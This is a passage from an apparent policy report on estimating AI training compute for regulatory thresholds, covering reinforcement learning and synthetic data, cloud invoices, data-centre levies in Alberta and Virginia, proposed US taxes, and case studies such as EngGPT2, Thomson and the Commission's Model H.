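Applying 40% to all 10 million hours would have given 1.4 × 10^25, almost twice as much.

The cluster's records don't cover the fourth step. Suppose the developer also bought two trillion tokens of private synthetic data, written by another company's model with 200 billion active parameters. Generating each token took two operations per parameter, so the purchase adds 8 × 10^23 operations and raises the total to 8.5 × 10^24. But if the supplier generated four tokens for every one it sold, the purchase adds 3.2 × 10^24 operations and raises the total to 1.09 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold.

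The buyer may not know the rejection rate or the size of the supplier's model. Casper and colleagues would let developers estimate such amounts from context and the market price of compute.

The test that Erben and colleagues propose would exclude both sets of synthetic data, leaving a total of only 7.5 × 10^24. Casper and colleagues would add the experiments, the abandoned run and the reward model to the EU total. At 30% utilisation, these add 2.8 × 10^24 and bring that total to about 1.4 × 10^25.

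These corrections are only as reliable as the labels the developer gives its jobs. Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports in which developers describe each activity and its purpose, justify any exemption, and show the calculation. An auditor could then check whether a job labelled as an experiment really contributed nothing to the final model.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning used to add little to total training compute. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that pre-training had accounted for 90–99% of training compute when lawmakers drafted the EU AI Act. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, or a sixth of the two combined. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%.

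Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. It also estimated that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 probably used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training. One more tenfold increase could therefore have made the two about equal, after which such rapid growth would be hard to sustain.

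Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together take less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would fall below that limit despite its large effect on the model.

Most of the chip time in reinforcement learning goes to generating responses. Gholipour and Assuncao (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, for long responses, over 90% of each step. Other papers from 2026 report similar or lower shares:

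- *SortedRL* (2026) puts generation at up to 70% of computing resources when responses can reach 16,000 tokens.
- *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured 65–72% of step time.
- *EfficientRollout* (2026) measured 58–71% for a model with seven billion parameters.
- *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found at least 50% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

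Generation can account for a much smaller share of the operations than of the time, because chips run at low utilisation while generating text. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the developer trains on every response once, generation accounts for a quarter of these operations, even if it takes 70% of the time. An estimator who excludes generation by subtracting 70% of the total operations would therefore subtract far too much.

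Discarded responses increase generation's share of the compute. In one comparison in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), the model generated 12,288 responses per step, while the number used for training varied. If a developer generates four responses for each one it trains on, generation takes eight operations per parameter for every token trained on, compared with six for training. Counting the discarded responses raises the total from 8 to 14 operations, or 75%.

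The Commission's example of 100 samples suggests that all the responses count. Erben and colleagues clearly count the responses used in training, because those responses depend on the model's current state. But in their annex, they allow developers to exclude outputs that never feed into a parameter update, which seems to cover the discarded responses.

In their example, AlphaGo Zero, searching for a move took about 540 times as much compute as training on it, and they count the whole search. They reason that its game positions would be much less useful for training another model. This distinguishes reinforcement learning from the reusable synthetic data they leave out.

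That distinction may not hold for language models. Gholipour and Assuncao partly support it, since a model usually needs new responses after each update. However, *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) saves the responses from a teacher's reinforcement learning and uses them to train students. One mathematics run produced 239,592 responses. Under the Commission's rule, the compute used to generate these responses would count towards the teacher's total, and also towards the student's unless the responses were public.

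## How bills and levies measure computing when operations are not metered

A developer that kept no job records usually still has its bills. Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour and don't count the operations their customers perform. Lawmakers have also based recent data-centre taxes on the value of the hardware, the electricity it uses or the money it earns, rather than on operations.

### What cloud companies charge for

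Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents chips for short training runs through Capacity Blocks. A customer reserves servers, most with eight chips each, for fixed dates. According to *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*, AWS charges the whole price up front and adds nothing for unused time, so an idle chip costs the same as a busy one. The later bill lists used and unused time separately, but "used" means only that a server was switched on.

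Under the terms in AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, customers can't cancel a block. AWS begins shutting down the servers 30 minutes before the block ends, so customers pay for a little time they can't use. If one of the larger linked systems develops a fault, the customer can keep using it or shut it down and ask for a repair. The terms don't mention a refund for the lost time.

Google charges for a reservation from when a customer creates it until the customer deletes it. During that time, reserved machines cost the same as running ones, according to Google Cloud's *About reservations*. Tencent Cloud, a Chinese provider, labels the charge for unused machines more clearly, as an "idle fee" that an estimator can subtract. In an example from its 2024 terms, a customer reserves three machines for January and starts one on the second day, while the other two continue to incur the fee.

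Some charges are not for chip time. AWS lets customers reserve computing capacity up to 120 days ahead and, since June 2026, cancel those reservations, sometimes for a fee (AWS, *Amazon EC2 Future-dated Capacity Reservations Now Supports Cancellation*, 2026). An estimator who converted the cancellation fee into hours would count computing that never took place.

Public supercomputing centres generally give researchers a budget of node-hours instead of billing them. A node is one server, so a job that holds 100 nodes with four chips each for 10 hours uses 1,000 node-hours, or 4,000 chip-hours. Centres typically deduct time for every node assigned to a job from its start to its end, even if some of the chips are idle. Some also deduct extra for high-priority jobs, so the total deducted exceeds the node-hours actually run. Policies on refunds for failed jobs vary.

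### Working backwards from an invoice

To find the most computation that a payment could have bought, an estimator divides it by the hourly price and multiplies the result by the chip's peak speed:

maximum FLOP = (payment / price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × *H*

AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* includes an invoice that can serve as a test. In March 2025, a customer reserves four servers, each with eight H100s, for 48 hours. The price is $31.464 per server-hour, and the reservation costs $6,041.09. The calculation runs as follows:

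1. $6,041.09 / $31.464 = 192 server-hours
2. 192 × 8 = 1,536 chip-hours
3. 1,536 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 = 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP

This is the upper bound for training in 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform 2.2 × 10^21 operations.

The customer also pays $346.52 for an operating system, which AWS charges for only while the servers are running. Dividing this by the hourly fee of $1.8432 gives 188 server-hours, because the customer switched off all four servers an hour early. The software fee is therefore better evidence of running time than the much larger fee for the chips. But standard Linux is free on these servers, so many invoices won't include a software fee.

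An estimator who divided the whole bill of $6,387.61 by the server price would get 203 server-hours, although four servers can supply only 192 in 48 hours. Using a price from the wrong date causes a larger error. By August 2026, AWS was charging $41.528 per hour for the same servers, 32% more than in March 2025. At that price, the reservation would appear to cover only 145 server-hours, and the upper bound would be 24% too low.

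AWS charges the price in effect on the day of purchase, even if the price changes before the reservation begins. The payment appears on the bill for the month of purchase, which may not be the month the customer used the chips. An estimator therefore needs the purchase date to find the price, and the reservation dates to find when the computing took place.

If an invoice doesn't name the chip, the estimate may still be fairly good. The table combines AWS's August 2026 prices for US regions with each chip's 16-bit peak speed.

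| Chip | Price per chip-hour | Peak speed (10^12 FLOP/s) | Most operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.475 | 312 | 7.6 × 10^17 |
| H100 | $5.191 | 989 | 6.9 × 10^17 |
| B300 | $14.04 | 2,250 | 5.8 × 10^17 |

The B300 costs almost ten times as much per hour as the A100, but the two differ by only about a third in operations per dollar. This pattern isn't reliable enough to set a strict upper bound on operations. AWS charges $2.214 an hour for an A100 that has more memory but is no faster at arithmetic, and 16-bit figures would understate what an H100 can do in 8-bit format.

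### Discounts, idle time and other work

Published prices are least reliable for the largest training runs. AWS limits an organisation to 256 servers (2,048 H100s) in Capacity Blocks on any one date. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need about 143 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. Meta used eight times as many chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. A developer renting on that scale normally negotiates its own price, and neither side is likely to publish it.

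Suppose a developer has paid $40 million to rent H100s, and an estimator divides that by AWS's price of $5.191 per chip-hour. The developer actually paid 25% less per chip-hour, left the chips idle for 10% of the time it held them, and used 20% of the remaining time to answer customers' queries.

| Assumption | Chip-hours (millions) | Upper bound (FLOP) | At 40% utilisation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
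| Full price, all time spent on training | 7.7 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Discounted price | 10.3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Discounted price, without idle time | 9.2 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Discounted price, without idle time or customer queries | 7.4 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Full price, without idle time or customer queries | 5.5 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 7.9 × 10^24 |

The first estimate is close to the correct one in the fourth row only because overlooking the discount happens to lower it about as much as counting idle time and other work raises it. An estimator who corrected for idle time and queries but not for the discount would put the model below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although it is slightly above.

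The safe choice for an upper bound is the lowest price the developer could plausibly have paid. The total also has to include computing from every supplier and from any chips the developer owns, which may have no hourly bill.

### Legal tests based on cost

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The bill based that cost on the average market price of cloud computing when training began, so two developers who used the same number of chip-hours would have had the same cost under the bill, even if one had a large discount and the other owned its chips.

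A cost test needs no utilisation figure, because the developer multiplies chip-hours by a price. But a developer whose chips run at 20% of peak needs twice as many hours as one whose chips run at 40%, so the same model costs twice as much under the test. The definition also left open whether to price all the hours a developer held the chips or only the hours the chips spent training. In the earlier example of a 90-day run with nine lost days, that choice changes the cost by 10%.

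At AWS's prices, the $100 million condition would rarely have made a difference, because a run that passed the first condition would usually have passed this one too. An H100 running at full speed in 16-bit format needs 28.1 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. That would have cost about $110 million at the March 2025 price and $146 million at the August 2026 price. At a realistic 40% utilisation, it would have cost $276 million and $365 million respectively.

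The second condition could matter for cheaper computing. In 8-bit format, the same chips at 40% utilisation would need 35.1 million chip-hours, which would cost $100 million at $2.85 per hour. A developer that found an average market price of $2.50 would be exempt, while one that used AWS's price would be covered. SB 1047 left the developer to assess the average price reasonably, so whether a model near the limit was covered could have depended on which cloud companies the average included.

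### Alberta's levy on hardware

The Canadian province of Alberta bases its levy on what the computing equipment cost. The levy applies to data centres with an electricity capacity of at least 75 megawatts and takes effect on 31 December 2026. News reports and law firms describe it as a 2% levy, but the formula in the Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Financial Statutes Amendment Act, 2025 (No. 2)* (2025) applies that rate to only part of the cost:

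levy = (45% × cost of equipment less than four years old + 15% × cost of older equipment) × rate

At the full 2% rate, a data centre with $2 billion of new equipment would pay $18 million a year, or 0.9% of the equipment's cost. Once the equipment was four years old, the levy would fall to $6 million. The amount doesn't depend on whether the chips trained a large model, answered queries or stood idle.

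The cost includes racks, cooling parts and network equipment as well as chips. Buying second-hand doesn't reduce the levy much, because the formula estimates the original cost from the price paid. If an operator pays $15,000 for a server that is at least three years old, the province divides the price by 15% and treats the server as having cost $100,000. If the result is unreasonable, the minister can substitute another figure. In a shared data centre, each customer pays the levy on its own hardware, because the bill charges whoever lawfully possesses the equipment.

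Even this levy depends partly on an electricity meter. The rate is 2% for power from the grid and 1% for power that the operator generates or adds to the grid. In the original bill, power generated and used on site without passing through the grid lowered the rate further. The Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Amendments to Bill 12* (2025) changed this in December 2025, so a connected data centre that generates half its power on site now pays 1.5% instead of the 1% the original formula gave. Sites with no connection to the grid pay nothing.

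Companies can deduct the levy from their Alberta corporate income tax. A profitable data centre will therefore pay no more tax overall, as the law firm BLG points out in *Data centre regulation in Alberta* (2026).

### Taxes on electricity

Virginia has taxed the electricity that data centres use since 1 July 2026, at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. This tax has an advantage over the others in this section because utilities already meter most of the power. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), the supplier adds the tax to the customer's bill as a separate line. An operator that generates its own power reports its usage to the state every quarter, and two state agencies check the figure.

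Electricity use follows computing more closely than hardware value does, since a busy chip draws more power than an idle one. But it also includes cooling and every other activity on the site. If each of the 20,000 H100s in the earlier 90-day example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the run would use about 60 million kilowatt-hours and the tax would be about $665,000. Renting the same chips for the run at AWS's August 2026 price would cost $224 million. Switching to chips that perform twice as many operations per kilowatt-hour would halve the tax for training the same model.

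The final rate in Virginia may be lower than 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. The state keeps no more than $600 million a year, the tax on about 55 billion kilowatt-hours, and returns most of any excess to operators in proportion to what they paid. If the tax raised $750 million, operators would get back about a fifth, so the effective rate would be roughly 0.9 cents. Calculating a company's electricity use from its tax payments would therefore require the amount it paid before the refund.

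*Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers*, a TaxProf Blog commentary on the tax, describes electricity as a reasonable proxy for the harm that data centres may do to others. Local harms such as strain on the power grid don't depend on what the chips are computing, so Virginia doesn't need to separate training from other work, as it would if it were measuring AI training.

In August 2026, Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced a similar nationwide tax. Her bill, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centres above one megawatt. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion kilowatt-hours. The tax would include power generated on site, but the bill has no rules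 on how to meter that power or what to do when a reading is missing.

### Taxes on receipts and tokens

In August 2026, Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed taxing the gross receipts of data centre operators at a low single-digit rate. Receipts are easy to measure when an operator rents out all its chips. A company that trains models in its own data centre may have no rental receipts, because it doesn't bill itself for using the chips.

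For the largest companies, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* sets a minimum taxable amount based on costs. It would add part of the cost of the buildings and equipment to the year's spending on items such as rent, wages and electricity, and then add a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The tax would apply to this total or to actual receipts, whichever was higher.

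The staff give no percentages, but a made-up example shows the effect. If a data centre's counted assets came to $300 million, its annual expenses to $200 million and the profit margin to 20%, the minimum would be $600 million. If its outside sales were only $100 million, the minimum would raise a 2% tax from $2 million to $12 million. The minimum would apply to operators with very large holdings, for instance more than $25 billion of data centre assets, and to a data centre that sells more than half its services to one very large customer, such as a company that spends at least $2 billion a year on such services.

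Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two colleagues proposed the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would tax AI companies on the value of their tokens or on their AI revenue, as Fortune (2026) reported, and the rate would rise with unemployment. In The American Prospect, Casar argued that measurement is not an obstacle, because AI companies already track usage to charge their largest customers.

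The main weakness of that argument is that each company decides what a token is. A developer could halve its token count by splitting text into pieces twice as long. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar said the bill taxes the higher of the two amounts to stop companies from gaming the definition. This makes the tax harder to avoid but ties it less closely to computing. A model with 200 billion active parameters needs ten times as many operations per token as one with 20 billion, and the price of a token may not reflect that difference. The number of tokens sold to customers also doesn't show how much computing went into training.

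| Levy | What it measures | Source of the figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta | Cost of computing equipment, adjusted for age and power supply | Operator's accounts and electricity records | Takes effect 31 December 2026 |
| Virginia | Electricity used | Supplier's bill, or operator's report for its own power | In force from July 2026 to June 2028 |
| Salinas bill | Electricity used | Not specified | Introduced August 2026 |
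| Wyden proposal | Receipts, with a minimum based on costs | Operator's accounts | White paper, August 2026 |
| Casar bill | Value of tokens or AI revenue, whichever is higher | AI company's sales records | Introduced August 2026 |

### The argument over taxing compute

Most critics of a compute tax object to its economic effects rather than to the difficulty of measuring compute. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that such a tax would slow productivity growth, push investment abroad and do little to protect government revenue.

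Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, called in 2024 for a tax on AI across Europe but admitted that he was unsure how to design it. To tax operations, a government would have to answer all the questions in the earlier sections of this report, such as which number formats to treat alike and whether to count repeated calculations. A developer would also have a financial reason to choose the lowest utilisation figure it could defend. Electricity and hardware are cruder measures of computing, but a utility or chip seller has its own record of the transaction that a tax authority can check.

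### No express fallback to capacity and hours

No known statute or public contract expressly substitutes chip capacity multiplied by hours for a missing reading of AI computing. The closest parallel among these proposals is Wyden's minimum, which uses costs to estimate receipts, rather than operations, when the real figure is missing or too low. Alberta and Virginia extend their existing tax assessment rules to the new levies, but neither adds a formula for estimating computing.

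Cloud companies and large developers seldom publish their contracts, so some may contain such a clause, but there is little need for one. A customer that reserves chips pays for capacity multiplied by hours, whatever the chips do. The bill therefore doesn't depend on a meter that could fail.

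## How far estimates depart from recorded usage

Few developers record how many operations a training run performs, so most tests of accuracy compare two estimates with each other, or an estimate with recorded chip-hours. Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and architecture-based estimates for 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough information for both methods. On average, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A regression between them had an R² of 0.897.

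An R² of 0.897 means that a straight line accounts for about 90% of the variation. Training compute varies enormously between models, so even a rough method can distinguish small models from huge ones and produce a high R². If the regression used logarithms and the models' compute had a standard deviation of one power of ten, the estimates would scatter around the line by a factor of about 2.1. R² also does not capture constant errors, so it would be 1 even if every hardware-based estimate were exactly twice the architecture-based one.

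The standard deviation is more informative than the average because it shows that the two estimates differ by more than a factor of two for at least one model. A footnote in the study treats the average of 1.4 as the higher estimate divided by the lower one, so no ratio can be below 1. If all 23 ratios were between 1 and 2, with an average of 1.4, their standard deviation couldn't be above about 0.5. The study cites earlier work in which the two methods never differed by more than a factor of two.

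The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so for a provider in the EU, a factor of 1.4 between two estimates is roughly the limit. If the provider reports the higher estimate and the lower one is true, the error is 29% of the reported figure, but in the reverse case it is 40%.

Erben and colleagues suggest that providers report both estimates and that regulators compare the geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. For estimates of 1.0 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.18 × 10^25, which is 18% above the lower estimate. The researchers rounded this up to 20% to set their limit for techniques that developers needn't track in detail.

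Averaging the two estimates helps when the truth lies between them, but much less when one contains a plain mistake. If a developer uses the 8-bit peak for a 16-bit run, the hardware-based estimate is twice the true value, and the geometric mean is still 41% too high even if the other estimate is correct. The proposal's comparison of the two estimates is more useful, because a large difference would prompt someone to look for the mistake.

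The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead of the geometric mean, without explaining the change. The two means are almost the same when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4. When the estimates differ by a factor of ten, the geometric mean is 3.2 times the lower estimate and the harmonic mean is 1.8 times the lower estimate.

Some of the difference between methods can come from the architecture-based estimate. Epoch AI's worked example is the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The model had about 210 million parameters and was trained on 7.5 billion tokens, so 6 × *P* × *D* gives 9.5 × 10^18 FLOP. Adding up the operations layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10^18, mainly because about 62 million of the parameters are in tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers, and the chip looks these up instead of multiplying by them. Two versions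 of the same method therefore differ by a factor of 1.36, almost as much as the two methods do on average. The tables hold a much smaller share of the parameters in large models.

### Why some of the agreement is built in

A more serious weakness of the 23-model comparison is that many developers report utilisation as MFU, and a hardware-based estimate that uses MFU reproduces the architecture-based one. The two estimates would agree even if the developer had entered the wrong number of chips, as long as the same wrong number appeared in both the MFU calculation and the hardware-based formula.

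The 23 pairs can't all be circular in this way, or they would agree almost exactly. But the circular ones lower the average difference. If 12 of the 23 pairs agreed exactly, the other 11 would have to differ by a factor of about 1.8 on average for the overall average to be 1.4. Independent estimates may therefore be off by more than a factor of 1.4 on average.

The problem doesn't arise if *U* comes from counters on the chips. It also doesn't arise if the estimator assumes a value such as 30%, although the comparison then mostly tests that assumption. Of the cases below, the problem affects EngGPT2, because its developers used their own MFU, but not Model H, because the Commission assumed 50%. Whether it affects Thomson depends on what its developers meant by utilisation.

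Hardware-based estimates can also be circular in a looser sense. If Epoch AI bases an assumed utilisation on the MFU of comparable models, the estimate still depends on architecture-based calculations for those models. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the architecture when it has enough information, because hardware-based estimates usually need an assumption about utilisation.

A better test is to calculate the implied utilisation from chip-hours and tokens that the developer recorded separately, as the AI Office can do with a provider's documentation.

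### Llama 3.1 405B and the implied utilisation

Llama 3.1 405B is an example of a very large training run. Its architecture-based compute estimate is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 10.7 million H100-hours at full 16-bit speed, or 27 days on the 16,384 H100s that Meta used.

The implied utilisation is 10.7 million divided by the number of H100-hours the run took. It would be 43% for 25 million hours and 30% for 35 million. Using the more detailed count by Erben and colleagues, 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, would raise these values to 46% and 33%. Without a record of the hours, an estimator could only assume that the run lasted two to four months, as large runs usually do, which on 16,384 chips implies a utilisation of 23% to 45%.

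The next step is to compare the implied utilisation with the developer's reported MFU. The reported value should normally be somewhat higher, because developers tend to measure MFU while training is running smoothly, and the chip-hours may also include restarts, repeated steps and setup time. If a developer reported 40% and the hours implied 35%, the run would have lost the equivalent of one hour in eight to slower training or these other uses.

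An implied utilisation well above the reported MFU would be more suspicious. It would mean either that the chip-hours were incomplete or that the developer used a faster number format than the estimator assumed.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the choice of peak speed

A compute estimate can depend heavily on the number format, as it does for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Erben and colleagues cite V3 among the evidence that 8-bit training is promising.

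If a cluster of this size trains a model for 100 days at 30% utilisation, and an H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, the 16-bit peak gives an estimate of 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With the same chips, days and utilisation, the 8-bit peak gives 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

A token count would settle which total is right, but it might not show which number format was used. If a calculation from the model's design and token count gave 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the chips would have averaged 30% of their 16-bit peak or 15% of their 8-bit peak. Both are plausible, since V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and Beam, another such model, averaged only 18%.

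### EngGPT2 and the difference between stages

The Italian company Engineering Group published unusually complete figures for EngGPT2, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. The company trained it on A100s and calculated the compute separately for each stage. The table's figures come from *EngGPT2*, except the last two percentages, which are the reported operations divided by the chips' capacity.

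| Stage | A100-hours | Average utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10^22 |
| Training on longer inputs | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10^20 |
| Mid-training | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Post-training | 4,000 | 8% | 3.6 × 10^20 |
| Total | 253,000 | 20% | 5.7 × 10^22 |

Utilisation differs so much between stages that using one stage's figure for another can cause a large error. Applying the 8% from mid-training to the 235,000 hours of pre-training would give 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half the reported amount. Applying the 21% from pre-training to all 253,000 hours would give 6.0 × 10^22 FLOP, only 4% too much, because pre-training took 93% of the time.

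Assuming a default utilization rate gives a less accurate estimate. At the Commission's 50%, the same chip-hours give 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 2.5 times the reported total and above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. Any rate over 35% would put EngGPT2 above that threshold, so an estimator using the 30–50% range that Epoch AI considers typical for large runs could not tell which side the model was on.

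An estimate based on the number of chips would also have overstated the GPU-hours. Pre-training lasted about 23 days on up to 512 GPUs. Running all 512 for the whole period would have used about 283,000 GPU-hours, 20% more than the company reported, so the cluster evidently wasn't at full size throughout.

The discrepancy in the stage with longer inputs is harder to explain. The stage took about 20 hours on up to 512 GPUs, so it could have used about 10,000 GPU-hours, but *EngGPT2* gives only 2,000. The stage may have used far fewer GPUs most of the time, or the figure may count server-hours, with four GPUs per server. Even 10,000 GPU-hours would add only about 2% to the total.

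The architecture provides a check on the total. With 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens, the short formula gives 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifth less than the reported 5.7 × 10^22. Part of the difference comes from rounding the active parameter count, since the paper's active share of 20.27% is 3.24 billion of the 16 billion parameters, which raises the result to 4.9 × 10^22. Attention could account for the rest. If the inputs were 4,096 tokens long, the usual attention term would add 0.8 × 10^22 and bring the total to 5.7 × 10^22.

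That match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the input length is an assumption and the utilisation figures are MFU. It suggests that the company's hours, tokens and MFU are consistent with one another, but it can't show whether the chips performed operations that MFU leaves out.

The check fails if the estimator enters all 16 billion parameters, because the short formula then gives 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than four times the reported total.

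Engineering Group classifies EngGPT2 as a general-purpose model even though it estimates the model's training compute at less than 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's threshold is only an indication, so a model below it can still qualify if it performs a wide enough range of tasks.

### What Thomson's 85% measures

Thomson Reuters built Thomson, a model for legal, tax and news work, by further training an existing open model, Qwen3.5-397B. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) used the Commission's hardware-based formula with a separate utilisation value for each stage. All the chips were Nvidia B200s, each with a 16-bit peak of 2,250 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

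| Stage | Chips | Days | Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 11.8 | 85% | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse responses | 64 | 0.7 | 66% | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, first stage | 240 | 2.7 | 35% | 4.3 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning, second stage | 256 | 5.7 | 56% | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Total | | | 65% (average) | 4.6 × 10^23 |

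The chip counts for reinforcement learning include 32 GPUs that ran another model to score Thomson's responses. The Commission excludes the training of such a model but not its use, so including these GPUs seems right. They contribute less than 6% of the total.

At a uniform 30% utilization, the same chips and days would give 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Chen and colleagues note that their total is 2.2 times as high and attribute most of the difference to the first and last stages. They describe 30% as conservative, which implies that their own values are more realistic.

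The 85% is very hard to accept as a share of peak arithmetic speed. At that share, each B200 would have sustained about 1,900 × 10^12 operations per second. Beam's B300s have the same 16-bit peak and reached about a quarter of that. A single H100 multiplying only large matrices couldn't exceed 74% of its peak, because its clock slowed under load.

The researchers say they estimated the values from measurements on a smaller version of Thomson, but their section on training compute doesn't define utilisation. The 85% looks more like the busy time that monitoring tools report as "GPU utilisation", which came close to 90% in Enskat and Wiesner's tests. The Commission's wording is ambiguous and can be read the same way.

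The values for reinforcement learning also suggest that the figures came from a monitoring tool. The researchers apply 35% and 56% to the GPUs that scored responses as well as to those that trained the model. Scoring means running a language model without training it, which seldom uses so much of a chip's arithmetic capacity. A monitoring tool is the simplest explanation for the figures, though none of this evidence proves it.

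The number of tokens would help settle the question. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion parameters per token, so the first stage would have processed about 2.5 trillion tokens at 85% of peak, as many as were used in EngGPT2's entire training, or about 600 billion at 21%, Beam's steady value. Long inputs would lower both numbers, because attention would use some of the operations. Chen and colleagues describe the architecture-based formula as a cross-check but give no result from it.

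A rough alternative estimate uses 21% utilization for the first two rows of the table and 15% for reinforcement learning, which is the average from the earlier example of rollout and updates. The total then falls to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a quarter of the published figure, which would mean that even the uniform 30% was too high. These values come from other models and an invented example, so the result shows only how much the estimate depends on the definition.

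The researchers report that utilisation in the small model's training varied by 16.5 percentage points in the first stage of reinforcement learning and 19.3 in the second. Treated as independent errors, these variations would change Thomson's total by about 13%. A wrong definition of utilisation would cause a much larger error, which the reported variation doesn't cover.

This case also shows a weakness in how Epoch AI grades its data. If a developer reports the chips, time, number format and utilisation, Epoch AI treats the resulting estimate as unambiguous. Thomson's developers reported all four, yet the correct figure could plausibly be a quarter of what they calculated.

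For the large model, the uncertainty has no legal effect. At full speed, the chips could have performed 7.1 × 10^23 operations, far below 10^25. The compute used to train the original model probably matters more, because the limit for modified models is one-third of that amount. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on 36 trillion tokens, the figure that *EngGPT2* gives for the earlier Qwen3, that training took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The upper bound for Thomson's training is 19% of this, so it wouldn't reach the limit.

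The choice could matter more for the small model. Chen and colleagues estimate that its additional training used 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, while a uniform 30% gives 8.6 × 10^22. Taken alone, only the first figure exceeds the threshold for general-purpose models.

### The Commission's Model H

The largest discrepancy may be in the Commission's own guidelines. The European Commission describes Model H as a language model with one billion parameters and takes its training time, 370,000 H100-hours, from the model card. As with Model B, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation:

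370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The annex gives 6.5 × 10^23, the highest total of the eight models that the Commission used to justify the threshold of 10^23.

The annex doesn't give Model H's token count, but by the short formula, a model with one billion parameters would have to process 110 trillion tokens to reach the estimated 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is three times the largest token count the Commission gives for any other language model in the annex.

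| Tokens | Architecture-based estimate (FLOP) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion, as for Model G | 6.0 × 10^22 | 5% |
| 36 trillion, as for Models C and E | 2.2 × 10^23 | 16% |
| 110 trillion | 6.6 × 10^23 | 50% |

With 10 trillion tokens, the total would be one-eleventh of the Commission's estimate and below the 10^23 threshold. The chip-hours alone are not enough to show this, because they put Model H above the threshold at any utilisation over 7.6%.

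The Commission doesn't name Model H, but the size, chips and hours suggest that it is Meta's Llama 3.2 1B.

Inaccuracies in the short formula can explain only a small part of an elevenfold gap. "One billion" could be rounded down from as many as 1.5 billion parameters. Attention also accounts for a larger share of the operations in small models, and would add a third to the total with a width of 2,048 and inputs of 8,192 tokens. Together these could double the architecture-based estimate, but a gap of more than five times would remain.

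The chips may have spent much of their time on work that the formula doesn't include, such as running a teacher model for distillation. If the teacher had 8 billion parameters, running it would take 16 billion FLOP per token, compared with 6 billion for training the student. Over 10 trillion tokens, the two together would take 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the implied utilisation would rise from 5% to 17%.

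The teacher would need about 30 billion parameters to account for the full 6.6 × 10^23 operations. A teacher with 70 billion parameters could not have processed all 10 trillion tokens in 16-bit format, because that would take 1.4 × 10^24 operations and the chips could perform at most 1.3 × 10^24.

Pruning could also contribute to the gap. A developer who prunes a model removes some of its parameters and then trains what is left. If the developer prunes in several steps, some of the recorded hours go to training a model with more parameters than the final one. If the developer finishes pruning before the recorded hours begin, pruning explains none of the gap.

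Either technique also makes it less clear which operations count. Running a teacher model during the student's training arguably contributes directly to parameter updates, so the compute it uses may count towards the 10^23 threshold.

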